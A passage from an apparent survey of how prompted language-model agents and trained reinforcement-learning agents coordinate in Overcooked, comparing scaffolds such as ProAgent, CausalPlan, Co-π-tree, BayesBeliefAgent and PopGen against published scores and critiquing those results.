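The prompt also includes the claim that Alice and Bob "have agreed to follow" certain conventions, with a placeholder for the conventions themselves. This is reasonable when two copies of the agent play together, because both receive the text. But Agashe and colleagues use the same prompt when the agent plays with the human proxy, which has not agreed to any conventions. The agent may therefore have conventions of its own after all, although they come from the people who wrote the prompt rather than from training.

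For each decision, the model receives an updated description of the game state in words. It includes what both players are holding, how many onions each pot contains, whether a soup is cooking, what is on the counters both players can reach, and how far each player is from each important place. Code calculates these distances along the shortest path and marks any place that is out of reach or behind the other player. The description ends with a list of available actions, and the model replies with a brief explanation and one action from the list.

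This gives the model more detailed control than ProAgent has. The model chooses a particular pot, dispenser or square of counter, whereas ProAgent's skill for putting an object on a counter does not specify which square. The text also gives distances, so the model can compare the players' positions. But the LLM-Coordination agent does not separately guess its partner's intention in Overcooked. Agashe and colleagues use that step in *Hanabi*, a card game in which players see only their partner's cards, but left it out of Overcooked because it would have added time and cost for little benefit.

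LLM-Coordination treats its text as equivalent to the information that a trained agent receives. The text may well contain the same facts, but a trained agent has to do more work to use them. The trained networks of Carroll and colleagues had to learn from their grids which squares are close together, whereas the language model is given the number of steps to the pot. As with ProAgent's text, the researchers chose this form because language models were bad at reading grids.

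Agashe and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mixtral 8x7B in this scaffold. All four were available by 2024, so they are now well behind the leading models.

### Why handing over can beat walking

The Counter Circuit position from Agashe and colleagues mentioned earlier shows what the model has to work with. Alice, the player that the language model controls, has an onion. Bob's hands are empty. The first pot contains one onion, the second is empty, and neither is cooking. The model receives these distances, where 0 means that the player is already next to the place:

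| Place | Steps from Alice | Steps from Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First onion dispenser | 0 | Alice is in the way |
| Second onion dispenser | 1 | 7 |
| Dish dispenser | 3 | 3 |
| First pot (one onion) | 6, with Bob in the way | 0 |
| Second pot (empty) | 7 | 1 |
| Serving hatch | 4 | 4 |
| Shared counter, four squares | 1, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 |

The model can put the onion in either pot, on any of the four shared squares, or on another nearby counter. It can also wait or move away.

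Putting the onion in the first pot, which needs two more, seems to follow most directly from the rules. But Alice would have to walk six steps around the ring, and Bob is standing in the only place where she could use that pot. The second pot is seven steps away, and using it would leave one onion in each pot and no soup cooking.

The table shows a better option. The second square of shared counter is right next to Alice and right next to Bob, and Bob is also right next to the first pot. If Alice puts the onion on that square, Bob can pick it up, turn round and put it in the pot without taking a step. Alice is still beside an onion dispenser, so she can fetch the next onion straight away. If both players have to turn to face the counter first, the two missing onions could go in like this:

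| Step | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns to the counter | Turns to the counter |
| 2 | Puts down the first onion | Waits |
| 3 | Turns to the dispenser | Picks up the first onion |
| 4 | Takes a second onion | Turns to the pot |
| 5 | Turns to the counter | Puts the first onion in the pot |
| 6 | Puts down the second onion | Turns to the counter |
| 7 | Free | Picks up the second onion |
| 8 | Free | Turns to the pot |
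| 9 | Free | Puts the second onion in the pot |

When the players hand the onions over, the pot starts cooking after nine steps, and Alice has three of those steps free to go for a dish. If she carried both onions herself, she would need 24 steps, because she would walk to the pot, back to the dispenser and to the pot again, and each trip takes six steps plus a turn and an "interact". If Bob also left at once to fetch an onion, the pot would be full after about 18 steps, as long as both players walked in the same direction. Handing the onions over therefore takes about half as long as the best plan in which both players walk.

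But this works only if Bob takes the onions. Agashe and colleagues use the same position in a 13-option multiple-choice question about what Bob intends to do. Four of the options are picking up an onion from one of the shared squares, and another is walking round to the second dispenser. Bob is empty-handed beside a pot that needs onions, so he has good reason to take one from the counter. But a partner who always carries onions around the ring might ignore the ones on the counter.

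If Alice guesses wrong, she loses little time at first, since putting the onion down takes two steps and picking it up again takes one. The next state would also show the onion still on the counter, a clue that Bob had not understood. Missing that clue and adding onions until all four squares were full would be a worse mistake. To avoid it, the model has to treat the hand-over as a test of how Bob plays and change its plan if he doesn't respond.

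### The argument, premise by premise

The case for prompting can now be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model already knows from text how to make soup and how to help a partner.
2. The scaffold describes the kitchen well enough for the model to use this knowledge.
3. The model has no private conventions, because it never trained on the game.
4. The model can work out what a new partner is doing and adapt to it.
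5. One model can therefore play well with many partners in many kitchens, without further training.

**Knowledge of cooking and helping.** Cooking is the easier half of the first premise, since the recipe is simple and the researchers include it in the prompt anyway. For knowing how to help, CoordinationQA, a question set by Agashe and colleagues, gives some evidence. It has three questions about each of 66 difficult moments from four cooperative games, and 25 of those moments are from Overcooked. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about the state of the game. No model reached 40% on the questions about the best next action, which is essentially what an agent has to decide during play.

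This counts against the premise, at least for those models. However, the researchers chose the moments because they were difficult, and many came from Hanabi, where players have less information. If such moments are rare in Overcooked, an agent could fail in most of them and still do well. Newer models may also do much better on the same questions. Test scores are therefore needed to show whether a model's knowledge is good enough for a particular kitchen.

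Readers can check part of the second premise by looking at how the prompts describe the kitchen. Agashe and colleagues include everything needed to spot the hand-over in Counter Circuit. The states that Zhang and colleagues print leave out the players' positions, so ProAgent's model could not tell from them which player was closer to a pot, and both players could end up going for the same job. A wasted trip takes only a few steps in Cramped Room but could take a dozen in Counter Circuit. Only scores from the different layouts can show how much this matters.

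Neither ProAgent nor the LLM-Coordination agents trained on Overcooked, so they could not have developed private conventions by playing with copies of themselves. But they can get habits from elsewhere. The prompt may contain agreed conventions or worked examples, and the controller may always choose the same one of two equally short routes. Two copies of the same agent would share these habits, just as two copies of a self-play agent do. To find out how much the habits matter, researchers need to compare an agent's scores when it is paired with a copy of itself and when it is paired with unfamiliar partners.

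An agent with no conventions of its own may still coordinate poorly with a partner that has some. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in the Forced Coordination layout. Two FCP agents playing together always passed onions over the first square of the shared counter and dishes over the third. Two MEP agents used only the first square for everything, while two COLE agents passed dishes over the first and onions over the first or second. When ProAgent played with an FCP agent there, the FCP agent held back from putting onions in the pots, which the researchers call inexplicable. A flexible partner would have to discover such a convention and follow it.

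**Adapting to the partner.** Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise, because supporters of prompting offer reasoning as a substitute for varied practice. Yet neither agent has much information about how its partner has played. The LLM-Coordination agent keeps a list of its own earlier actions but not its partner's. ProAgent, as tested, kept at most one earlier record and made no explicit prediction.

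Both agents can still react to the current state. If a partner puts the last onion in the pot, the next state shows a full pot, and a sensible player fetches a dish. Zhang and colleagues observed similar behavior from ProAgent in kitchens with two pots. When one pot was cooking and the other was an onion short, ProAgent added the onion before fetching a dish, by which time the first soup could be ready. Reacting this way may be enough with a partner who behaves sensibly, but it would be less useful with one who follows an unusual routine, because the player would have to remember several earlier moves to see the pattern. Finding out how well it works would require tests with a range of unfamiliar partners.

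**One model for every partner and kitchen.** The conclusion is that one model can play with every partner and in every kitchen without separate training, and that it plays well. Prompted agents avoid this training by design, which is a real advantage over agents that need a separate network for each kitchen. Whether they play well depends entirely on the scores. Prompting also still takes some work for each game. Agashe and colleagues acknowledge that good results require careful manual work on the initial prompt, and they write a separate description of each layout.

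Zhang and colleagues also claim that ProAgent's readable reasoning is an advantage, whatever its scores. A person who sees ProAgent fetch a dish can read the analysis that came before it, whereas a trained network provides only probabilities for six actions. The analysis helps people find mistakes, but it can be clear and still wrong, as the model's false report about empty hands shows.

Prompting also moves much of the computation from before the game to during it. Strouse and colleagues needed several days to train an FCP agent, but a language model has to process a long prompt every time it chooses a new task. Agashe and colleagues describe their agents as much larger and slower than the trained ones, and then unsuitable for real-time play. In their tests, the game could be held until the model answered, but a human partner would not wait.

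## The case for combining the two: learned corrections, distilled policies and generated partners

The language models in ProAgent and the LLM-Coordination agents are slow to respond and sometimes choose actions that the game does not allow. Trained agents act quickly and have learned which actions work, but most play well only with familiar partners in a single kitchen. Some researchers therefore want to combine the two approaches.

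Four designs from 2025 and 2026 use a language model at different stages. In CausalPlan and BayesBeliefAgent, the language model chooses the player's tasks during the game, and other code corrects or interrupts it. In Co-π-tree and PopGen, the language model works only before the game, when it writes a policy or a set of practice partners. PopGen's agent plays without a language model, so a high score for it doesn't show that a language model plays well.

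### CausalPlan: correcting the model with recorded play

In *CausalPlan*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) put four open language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into ProAgent's scaffold. The models often chose actions that made no sense at the time, such as putting an onion in a pot before picking one up, or that were not on the list of actions. Even the largest, Llama-70B, made many such mistakes in Cramped Room. Prompting the model to think again, as ProAgent's scaffold does, doesn't help if it keeps making the same mistake.

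CausalPlan, published in August 2025, instead consults a record of how another agent played. It prepares this record in three steps:

1. A trained MEP agent plays the game for 200,000 steps. Code labels each movement with the last task the agent completed, so the whole walk from the onions to the pot counts as "pick up onion".
2. Code turns each moment into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the player is holding an onion, whether the pot contains two onions, and what the player's previous task was. Cramped Room has 21 features and seven possible next actions.
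3. For each action, a small network learns to predict whether the agent will do it next. Training also adjusts a number η, between 0 and 1, for each pair of feature and action. This number estimates the probability that the feature influences the action, and a small penalty discourages links that don't improve the predictions.

The result is a table of numbers linking situations to actions. In Cramped Room, when a player has just picked up an onion, the link to putting an onion in the pot is 0.6, the link to leaving it on a counter is 0.5, and the link to filling a dish is 0. When a pot has two onions, the link to putting an onion in the pot is 0.9.

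During the game, the language model proposes some actions, each with its own probability. For each proposal a, CausalPlan adds up the links from all the features that are currently true:

p_causal(a) = Σ η(j, a), summed over every true feature j.

It then mixes this score with the model's probability:

p_final(a) = γ · p_model(a) + (1 − γ) · p_causal(a).

CausalPlan turns the mixed scores into probabilities with *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. It then picks the next action at random according to these probabilities. The researchers set γ to 0.5 in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where they tuned it for three of the four models after weak early results.

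Suppose the player has just picked up an onion and the pot contains two. The model assigns a probability of 0.4 to putting the onion in the pot and 0.6 to leaving it on the counter. If the links above are the only ones that matter, the causal scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The mixed scores are then 0.95 and 0.55, and after softmax the player puts the onion in the pot 60% of the time, up from 40% under the model alone.

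The formula also makes play more random. If two proposed actions have the same causal score, softmax limits how much the model's preference can affect the choice. Even if the model gives one action a probability of 1 and the other 0, CausalPlan chooses the favoured action only 62% of the time at γ = 0.5.

A separate rule applies when none of the model's proposals is on the list of legal actions. CausalPlan then ignores the model and takes the action with the highest causal score:

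a = the action on the list that maximises p_causal(a).

This avoids another query, and it means that the player always has something to do.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the links capture cause and effect, and they prove that their method can recover the true links given enough data and several assumptions, including that no hidden factor influences the actions. But the data come from one trained agent's play, so the links reflect both the game's rules and that agent's habits. For example, the table contains a link of 0.7 from delivering a soup to picking up an onion. No rule requires a player to fetch an onion after a delivery, but the MEP agent often did. CausalPlan doesn't change the language model's weights, but it still needs recorded play and about three hours of training to fit the links.

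To find out which part of the method helps, Nguyen and colleagues tested several versions in Cramped Room, with Llama-8B as the language model and five kinds of trained agent as partners:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| One prompt for analysis and choice, as in ProAgent | 110.7 |
| Separate prompts for analysis and choice | 121.3 |
| Separate prompts and mixed scores, no fallback rule | 141.3 |
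| Full CausalPlan | 150.7 |

The full method adds 40 points, or two soups per game. Mixing the scores accounts for about half of this gain, and the fallback rule for about a quarter. The remaining quarter comes from splitting the prompt, which also adds a larger model, Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R, to write the analysis. The gain depends on the partner. Compared with the version that only splits the prompt, full CausalPlan scored at least 40 points more with four kinds of partner but 20 points less with FCP agents.

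The researchers also replaced the MEP agent's recorded play with play by Llama-8B. The average fell to 125.3, with a stated error of 30.7, only four points above the version with separate prompts and no causal scores. The link from picking up an onion to putting one in the pot disappeared. In this kitchen, most of the benefit of the causal scores therefore came from the trained agent's play. That fits the argument for combining the two approaches, but gives less support to the idea that language models mainly need help with causal reasoning.

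CausalPlan also makes slow language-model agents slower. On Nvidia H100 processors, a 400-step game with Llama-8B took about 15 minutes with CausalPlan and five without it. With Llama-70B, the time rose from 40 minutes to 68, or about ten seconds per step. The larger model scored higher, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it beat the trained agents in three of the five kitchens.

### Co-π-tree: writing the policy before the game

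A language model can make its decisions before the game starts, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it during play. Co-π-tree (Zhang et al., June 2026) uses GPT-4o to write a policy as Python code, which then plays the game without further queries.

The policy consists of two *decision trees*, sets of if-then rules. The prediction tree infers what the partner is doing. For instance, if the partner's last task was to pick up an onion and the partner is still holding one, the tree predicts that the partner will put it in a pot. The action tree then chooses the player's own task, and its rules can depend on the prediction. Like ProAgent's prompt, the trees leave out the players' positions, and separate code finds the route to the chosen object.

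GPT-4o builds and revises the trees over ten rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the rules, the list of tasks and some example scenes, and writes the prediction tree and then the action tree in words.
2. A further prompt has GPT-4o turn both trees into a Python function.
3. The function plays with a practice partner. Code records the score and a description of each scene, with the chosen task, whether the task was possible and whether the prediction about the partner was correct.
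4. If the score at least equals the best so far, the new trees replace the old ones. Otherwise the old trees stay.
5. GPT-4o receives the record for the trees that were kept, identifies the one branch that seems to waste the most time, and proposes a change to that branch only. This proposal goes into the prompt for the next round.

The last step requires finding which decision was at fault, which the score of a whole game does not show. Reinforcement learning has to solve the same problem. PPO does so statistically, from millions of moves, whereas GPT-4o looks for the fault in a written record of play. Co-π-tree therefore needs far less practice than a trained agent, but it still needs some because each tree learns from games with a particular partner.

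Zhang and colleagues give an example from Cramped Room, where the practice partner was a behaviour-cloned copy of human play. The first version of the trees averaged 160.0 points and the final version 186.7. In the original action tree, a player with empty hands fetched a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. In the revised tree, the player fetches a dish only if no pot needs onions. Another change covers a player holding a dish when no soup is ready. A third allows the prediction that an empty-handed partner will fetch a dish, whereas the first version always predicted an onion.

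Because the rules are readable, we can check whether these changes make sense, and some of them don't. In Cramped Room, a ready soup means the only pot is full, so the first change should make no difference there. Under the revised rule for holding a dish, the player should pick up an onion when the pots are idle, which is impossible with a dish in hand. The Python version may have corrected this, since the coding prompt allows GPT-4o to add a function that replaces illegal actions. The extra 27 points, a little over one soup per game, probably came from the remaining changes or from chance.

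Zhang and colleagues also tested the trees with unfamiliar partners. In four of the kitchens, the revisions raised the average score by 12 to 19 points, and GPT-4o's first version already earned 87% to 95% of the final score. This supports the claim that a language model knows a good deal about the game before it plays, at least when it receives the rules and other code handles movement. In Forced Coordination, the revisions made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tree can adapt to its practice partner's habits for passing items over the counter, which do not work with another partner. Co-π-tree can therefore learn private conventions much as self-play agents do, although its policy is a set of written rules.

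The prediction tree is also less useful than the design suggests. The researchers tested a version in which GPT-4o wrote the prediction tree first but the action tree did not use its predictions. With trained partners, this version scored higher than the full one in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and starting position. A version with no prediction tree scored lower than this one in all ten. Writing the prediction tree first seems to have helped GPT-4o write better rules for its own player, even where the predictions didn't help during play.

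Co-π-tree's clearest advantage is its efficiency. Zhang and colleagues report that it makes 77.7% fewer queries to a language model than the mean for ProAgent and CausalPlan. Its average decision time during play is 97.1% lower than their mean, which makes it about 34 times as fast. The researchers averaged both figures over five repeated evaluations.

The two percentages measure different stages. Co-π-tree makes all its queries while it builds the trees. At four queries per round, ten rounds take about 40, plus any needed to repair faulty code. ProAgent and CausalPlan need new queries in every game, so the saving grows with each game played after the trees are finished. The latency figure covers only play, not the time spent building the trees, which matters if a new kitchen has to work immediately. However, Zhang and colleagues reused finished trees unchanged in other kitchens, and the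 trees often kept most of their performance. ProAgent coped best with new kitchens, but it had to query its model throughout play.

### BayesBeliefAgent: deciding when to change the plan

A language-model agent's plan can go out of date if its partner changes direction while the agent is still carrying out a task. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) addresses this with BayesBeliefAgent, which adds a calculation that estimates the partner's current task and determines when the model should plan again.

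The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each explanation according to how well it predicts new evidence. Here, the explanations are the tasks that the partner might be doing, and the evidence is the partner's movements. If b(ψ) is the earlier probability of task ψ, the new probability is

b_new(ψ) ∝ b(ψ) × Π π(aₗ | ψ),

where π(aₗ | ψ) is the probability of the partner's move aₗ if it is doing task ψ, and Π multiplies these probabilities over the recent moves. The sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. The agent doesn't know how its partner moves, so it uses its own controller as a model and works out what it would do if it had that task. The starting probabilities come from a count of the tasks that the partner has completed earlier in the game, so a partner who has washed many plates seems more likely to be washing plates now.

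The agent interrupts its own task if the partner's recent moves have a combined probability below 0.04 under its best guess. To avoid overreacting, it does this only when the best guess has stayed the same for three updates and has a probability of at least 0.65, the agent is partway through a task, and at least six steps have passed since the last interruption.

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be heading for the rice on the left or the sink on the right. The agent's controller would step left 90% of the time on the way to the rice and 10% of the time on the way to the sink. After the partner takes two steps left, the probability of rice is 99%. The partner then steps right, which lowers it to 90%. After a second step right, the probability of all four moves, assuming the partner was heading for the rice, is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008. This is below the threshold of 0.04, so the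 agent stops its current task and queries the language model again. The new prompt gives rice and sink equal probability.

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito-AI, an extension of Overcooked-AI with more jobs to divide. Players chop and grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice, add tortillas and wash plates. Each game lasts 2,400 steps and takes place in one of three kitchens, called Open, Ring and Forced Coordination. The scores are not comparable with those in the standard game.

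The partners were 12 agents trained with PPO to prefer particular jobs, as in hidden-utility self-play. The researchers divided them into three groups of four by the jobs their preferences concerned: plating and washing, chopping and boiling rice, or fetching mushrooms and rice. Each agent received either a bonus or a penalty for each of its group's two jobs, which gives four combinations. For example, one agent might receive a bonus for plating and a penalty for washing.

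The table gives average scores across the three groups. GAMMA and TALENTS are trained agents. GAMMA practises with partners that a generative model produces from recorded play, and TALENTS also estimates which known style of play its current partner is using.

| Agent | Open | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent (GPT-4o) | 556 | 248 | 3 |
| ProAgent (GPT-5.2) | 530 | 236 | 3 |
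| BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-4o) | 1,097 | 467 | 14 |
| BayesBeliefAgent (GPT-5.2) | 1,080 | 487 | 18 |
| GAMMA | 747 | 879 | 55 |
| TALENTS | 904 | 1,064 | 42 |

BayesBeliefAgent scores about twice as much as ProAgent in Open and Ring, and has the highest average of any agent in Open. But a trained agent leads in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, in one of them by only three points. In Ring, TALENTS scores more than twice as much as BayesBeliefAgent. Both kinds of agent choose from a list of 27 tasks, so a ready-made controller can't explain the difference. Goel and colleagues conclude that the language model's choice of tasks is still a major bottleneck.

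The comparison with ProAgent shows that knowing what a partner is doing isn't enough to coordinate well. In Open, ProAgent identified the partner's task correctly 78% of the time and BayesBeliefAgent 79%. Goel and colleagues then measured the *belief-action gap*, which is how often an agent was right about its partner but still chose or continued a task that didn't fit. The rate was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.20 for BayesBeliefAgent in Open, 0.38 and 0.28 in Ring, and 0.47 and 0.42 in Forced Coordination. People decided which tasks fitted together, so the measure depends partly on their view of good teamwork.

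The researchers also tested the GPT-4o version with parts removed. In Open, the full agent averaged 1,097. It scored 1,012 when the estimate only triggered interruptions and 854 when the estimate only appeared in the prompt. With neither, it scored 790, which is 234 points more than ProAgent. More than two fifths of the gain over ProAgent in this kitchen therefore comes from something other than the Bayesian estimate, possibly the longer prompt. Individual scores vary widely, with standard deviations of around 400 points for two of the three partner groups, so the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance.

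Replanning more often can produce similar scores. In Open, with partners who prefer plating or washing, an agent that could interrupt its task every ten steps scored 1,490, against 1,533 for BayesBeliefAgent, but it replanned 43 times per game instead of twice. With partners who prefer chopping or boiling rice, frequent replanning scored higher, at 515 against 337. The calculation's main benefit over simpler rules is therefore that it needs fewer extra queries, so play pauses less often.

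### PopGen: writing the practice partners

MEP rewards practice partners for acting differently, which can produce agents that take different routes while doing the same job. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses a language model to describe different ways of playing.

The researchers first give Google's Gemini 3 Flash a description of the game and have it write short descriptions of possible players, such as an "onion-to-pot master". It writes more than they need, so they prompt it again to select the best. To measure variety, they convert each description into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the average distance between the embeddings. Two players who both carry onions should therefore count as similar even if they walk by different routes.

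Gemini 3 Flash then writes each player as a program. The program plays several test games, and Gemini 3 Flash judges from pictures and records of these games whether it behaved as described. If too few games match the description, the larger Gemini 3 Pro suggests corrections, and Gemini 3 Flash tries again. In Overcooked, the finished programs used as practice partners matched their descriptions in only 63% of test games on average.

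The language model has no role after this point. A neural network learns by PPO with the finished programs as partners, and practises more with those it scores badly with, as in MEP. PopGen mainly supports the case for training, because reinforcement learning produces the agent that plays, while the language model supplies ideas about how people might divide the work.

Teiletche and colleagues tested this agent in a kitchen called Large Room, which is not one of the standard five. Players start the pot themselves and also earn rewards for completing parts of the job. The test partners were four simple programs the researchers wrote without a language model. One puts onions in the pot, another does that and also starts the pot, and neither serves soup. The other two only collect and serve soup. The trained agent has to do the rest of the work.

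The researchers counted what the trained agent did in each game. The table gives averages over the four test partners:

| Agent's training | Onions put in the pot | Soups taken from the pot |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen partners | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| CoMeDi | 6.1 | 0.5 |
| MEP | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| FCP | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Self-play partners | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The agents trained with self-play partners or by FCP put no onions in the pot, even when their partner only served soup. In those games nobody made soup, and the team scored 0. The agent trained with PopGen partners changed its job to suit its partner. With each partner that only served soup, it put about 5.2 onions in the pot per game. With the partner that filled and started the pot, it added only 0.2 onions but took out 10.4 soups and delivered 8.1 of them.

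The scores are less clear-cut than these counts. PopGen's agent averaged 120.9 and CoMeDi's 86.3, but both varied considerably between training runs. Most of PopGen's average comes from its score of 341 with the partner that fills and starts the pot. With the two partners that only serve soup, PopGen's agent scored 53 with each, while CoMeDi's scored 141 and 112. In a separate test of PopGen's partners, variety seemed to help. Agents that practised with only one or two programs scored about 0 with their worst test partner, and those that practised with at least three scored higher.

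Teiletche and colleagues attribute the missing onions to the practice partners. They trained 20 self-play agents and paired each with a copy of itself. On average, fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of what these pairs did, so an agent that practised with them rarely needed to fetch an onion. FCP's pool came from the same training runs and had the same problem.

These self-play agents also played very poorly. For all 20 pairs, deliveries rounded to 0% of their actions. In the standard kitchens, the self-play pairs that Gessler and colleagues trained delivered between 8 and 14 soups a game. The agents in Large Room may have learned to collect the rewards for handling onions but never learned to deliver soups. The counts show what happens when every practice partner does the same part of the work, but not that a well-trained FCP agent would fail in the same way. Teiletche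 and colleagues also tested no people or prompted agents, so their results don't show whether PopGen's agent would play better than ProAgent.

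## Scores when both players are of the same kind

A matched-pair score measures how well an agent plays with a partner that has the same habits, so neither has to adjust to the other.

Researchers who train agents mostly treat the self-play score as a minimum requirement. Self-play training adjusts a network's weights to raise this score, so a high one confirms that the training worked. Carroll and colleagues used it as, in effect, the agent's expected score, then measured how far the team fell below it when the human proxy replaced one of the players. The CECP researchers began their comparison of methods with cross-play.

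The score is more informative for a prompted model, which has never practised the game and might not be able to play it at all. If a pair scores about as well as trained agents, that is evidence of ability. Agashe and colleagues make this argument for their language models. But the two copies share any conventions written into the prompt, so a good score doesn't mean that either copy would do well with an unfamiliar partner.

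### The scores in the five kitchens

Agashe and colleagues compared two kinds of trained agent with four language models. Each row gives the average score of a matched pair, with the stated error:

| Pair | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO self-play | 198.8 ± 4.1 | 167.2 ± 3.6 | 190.8 ± 4.3 | 151.9 ± 3.3 | 122.3 ± 3.8 |
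| PBT | 216.9 ± 1.3 | 190.1 ± 8.6 | 173.8 ± 18.3 | 169.5 ± 10.1 | 140.1 ± 13.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 173.3 ± 6.7 | 260.0 ± 11.6 | 140.0 ± 0 | 180.0 ± 11.6 | 160.0 ± 0 |
| GPT-4o | 160.0 ± 0 | 166.7 ± 5.4 | 66.7 ± 21.8 | 120.0 ± 9.4 | 160.0 ± 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.6 ± 14.4 | 200.0 ± 9.4 | 113.3 ± 5.4 | 46.6 ± 14.4 | 100.0 ± 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.3 ± 10.9 | 46.6 ± 10.9 | 40.0 ± 0 | 66.6 ± 14.4 | 53.3 ± 5.4 |

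*Evaluating Multi-Agent Coordination Abilities in Large Language Models* (Agashe, Fan and Wang, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the same figures for the trained agents. It describes them as averages from 100 games, with the spread measured across five training runs.

Agashe and colleagues do not state how many games the language models played in this test, but every average and error in those four rows fits exactly three games. For example, GPT-4-turbo's result in Cramped Room fits two games with nine soups and one with eight, and GPT-4o's result in Coordination Ring fits two games with two soups and one with six. An error of zero means that all three games ended with the same score, which is likely when a model gives nearly the same answers each time. It isn't evidence that the pair would score the same from other starting positions.

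Agashe and colleagues claim that GPT-4-turbo agents "outperform or match the overall performance of RL methods across all layouts". This is true of the average score over the five layouts, which is 182.7 for GPT-4-turbo, 178.1 for PBT and 166.2 for PPO. However, the lead over PBT is less than five points, or about one soup in every four games, and it comes from a single layout, Asymmetric Advantages. On average across the other four, PBT leads by 175.1 to 163.3.

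The claim is false if it is meant to hold in every kitchen. Both kinds of trained agent beat GPT-4-turbo in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the better of the two delivers about two more soups per game than GPT-4-turbo. According to the caption of the researchers' table, which is more accurate, GPT-4-turbo has the best score in three of the five kitchens.

The evidence for those three leads varies in strength. In Asymmetric Advantages, GPT-4-turbo is ahead of PBT by three and a half soups per game, far more than the errors could explain. In Forced Coordination, it is ahead by 10.5 points, which is less than its own stated error. In Counter Circuit, it is ahead by one soup, and whether chance could explain that depends on what PBT's error of 13.9 measures. Agashe, Fan and Wang describe it as a standard deviation across training runs, which would make the lead fairly clear. If it is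 instead a standard error, which is what Carroll and colleagues reported when they established these baselines, the lead could easily be luck.

The case that language models match trained agents depends on GPT-4-turbo, because the other models do much worse. GPT-4o beats both trained pairs only in Counter Circuit, and Mixtral only in Asymmetric Advantages. GPT-3.5-turbo trails in every kitchen. In all four kitchens where one person can make a soup, its pairs score less than one competent person could alone, according to the rough estimates that Carroll and colleagues used to discard bad games.

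In 2023, Agashe, Fan and Wang tested pairs of GPT-4 agents, which scored 220 in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 180 in Coordination Ring, 200 in Forced Coordination and 160 in Counter Circuit. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-4-turbo in four of these layouts and the same in the fifth. In Cramped Room, GPT-4 was three points ahead of PBT, while GPT-4-turbo was 44 behind. In Coordination Ring, PPO still led GPT-4 by about half a soup's worth of points.

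The two versions use different models and different prompts. The 2023 prompt required the model to include a guess about its partner's intention in its analysis. Agashe and colleagues later dropped this step for Overcooked, mainly to save time and cost. Scores fell by one to two soups per game in the four kitchens, and either change could be the cause.

### Movement and division of work

GPT-4-turbo scores lower than the trained agents in the two kitchens where the main difficulty is keeping the players from blocking each other. It scores higher in the two where players cannot collide, and in Counter Circuit, where they can walk much less by passing onions over the counter.

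The controller may explain part of this pattern. In the 2023 version, once the model has chosen a task, the controller finds the shortest route by breadth-first search and keeps moving the player until the task is done. If the two players block each other, the code either queries the model for another task or moves the player away by a fixed rule. A trained network instead chooses each step separately. Over millions of training steps with a copy of itself, it can learn when that copy will reach and leave the pot.

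Such delays add up in Cramped Room because it has only one pot. PBT's pairs deliver a soup about every 37 steps and GPT-4-turbo's about every 46. Each soup takes 20 steps to cook, so the pot is not cooking for about 17 steps per soup with PBT and 26 with GPT-4-turbo. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, the partner is never in the way, so the shortest route is usually good enough.

Agashe and colleagues suggest more broadly that the language models succeed because both players can see the whole kitchen, so the model can usually choose a sensible task from the current state without working out what its partner believes. Their results in the card game Hanabi fit this explanation. Hanabi players have to interpret each other's hints, and GPT-4-turbo scores 13.3 out of 25, while matched pairs of trained agents score about 24.

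The researchers also compared the four models' average game scores with how well they answered the CoordinationQA questions. In Overcooked, the correlation was 0.88 for questions about the state of the game and 0.66 for questions about the partner's intentions. These correlations are much weaker evidence than the Hanabi scores. With only four models, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.88 about 12% of the time.

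In two extra kitchens in the 2023 study, the prompted pair's score depended heavily on its instructions. In one of them, Gated Delivery, a gate closes off the serving hatch. Only a player with empty hands can open it, and it soon closes again, so a player carrying soup needs the partner's help. Two GPT-4 agents scored 0 with the standard prompt and 180 after the researchers added an instruction to help the partner when the situation demands it. PBT and PPO agents trained in that kitchen scored 178.6 and 134.9 without being told to help.

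In the second kitchen, Locked, one player can be stuck behind a gate with a finished soup. PBT scored 175.8 there, and GPT-4 scored 160 with the standard prompt. The added instruction raised GPT-4's score to 240 according to one table and 220 according to another. PBT was therefore ahead in both kitchens with the standard prompt, but the added instruction put GPT-4 ahead by less than two points in the first kitchen and by at least 44 points in Locked.

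### Were the trained agents near their ceiling?

In Asymmetric Advantages, the trained pairs in this comparison almost certainly scored far below the maximum possible, so beating them is less of an achievement for a language model. GPT-4 scored 280 points there, so a pair can deliver at least 14 soups, but PPO averaged about eight and PBT between nine and ten. Carroll and colleagues had already noticed that their self-play agents used only one of the two pots.

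Scores with the human proxy support the same conclusion. Carroll and colleagues found that, from one seat in Asymmetric Advantages, an agent trained with a human copy scored higher with the proxy than a pair of self-play agents did. They suggested that reinforcement learning had trouble learning the human copy's job. HSP's scores with the proxy on that layout, 300 and 217 from the two seats, are also both higher than PBT's matched-pair score, even though a copy of a human player is normally a weaker partner than a well-trained agent.

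Carroll and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a planning program, which worked as follows:

1. Before the game, the program calculated the shortest joint movements between every combination of starting squares and destinations.
2. It used these distances to work out the cost of tasks such as fetching an onion or serving a soup.
3. During the game, it searched for the cheapest sequence of tasks for both players together.
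4. Each player took only the first step of its part of the plan. The program then planned again from the new position.

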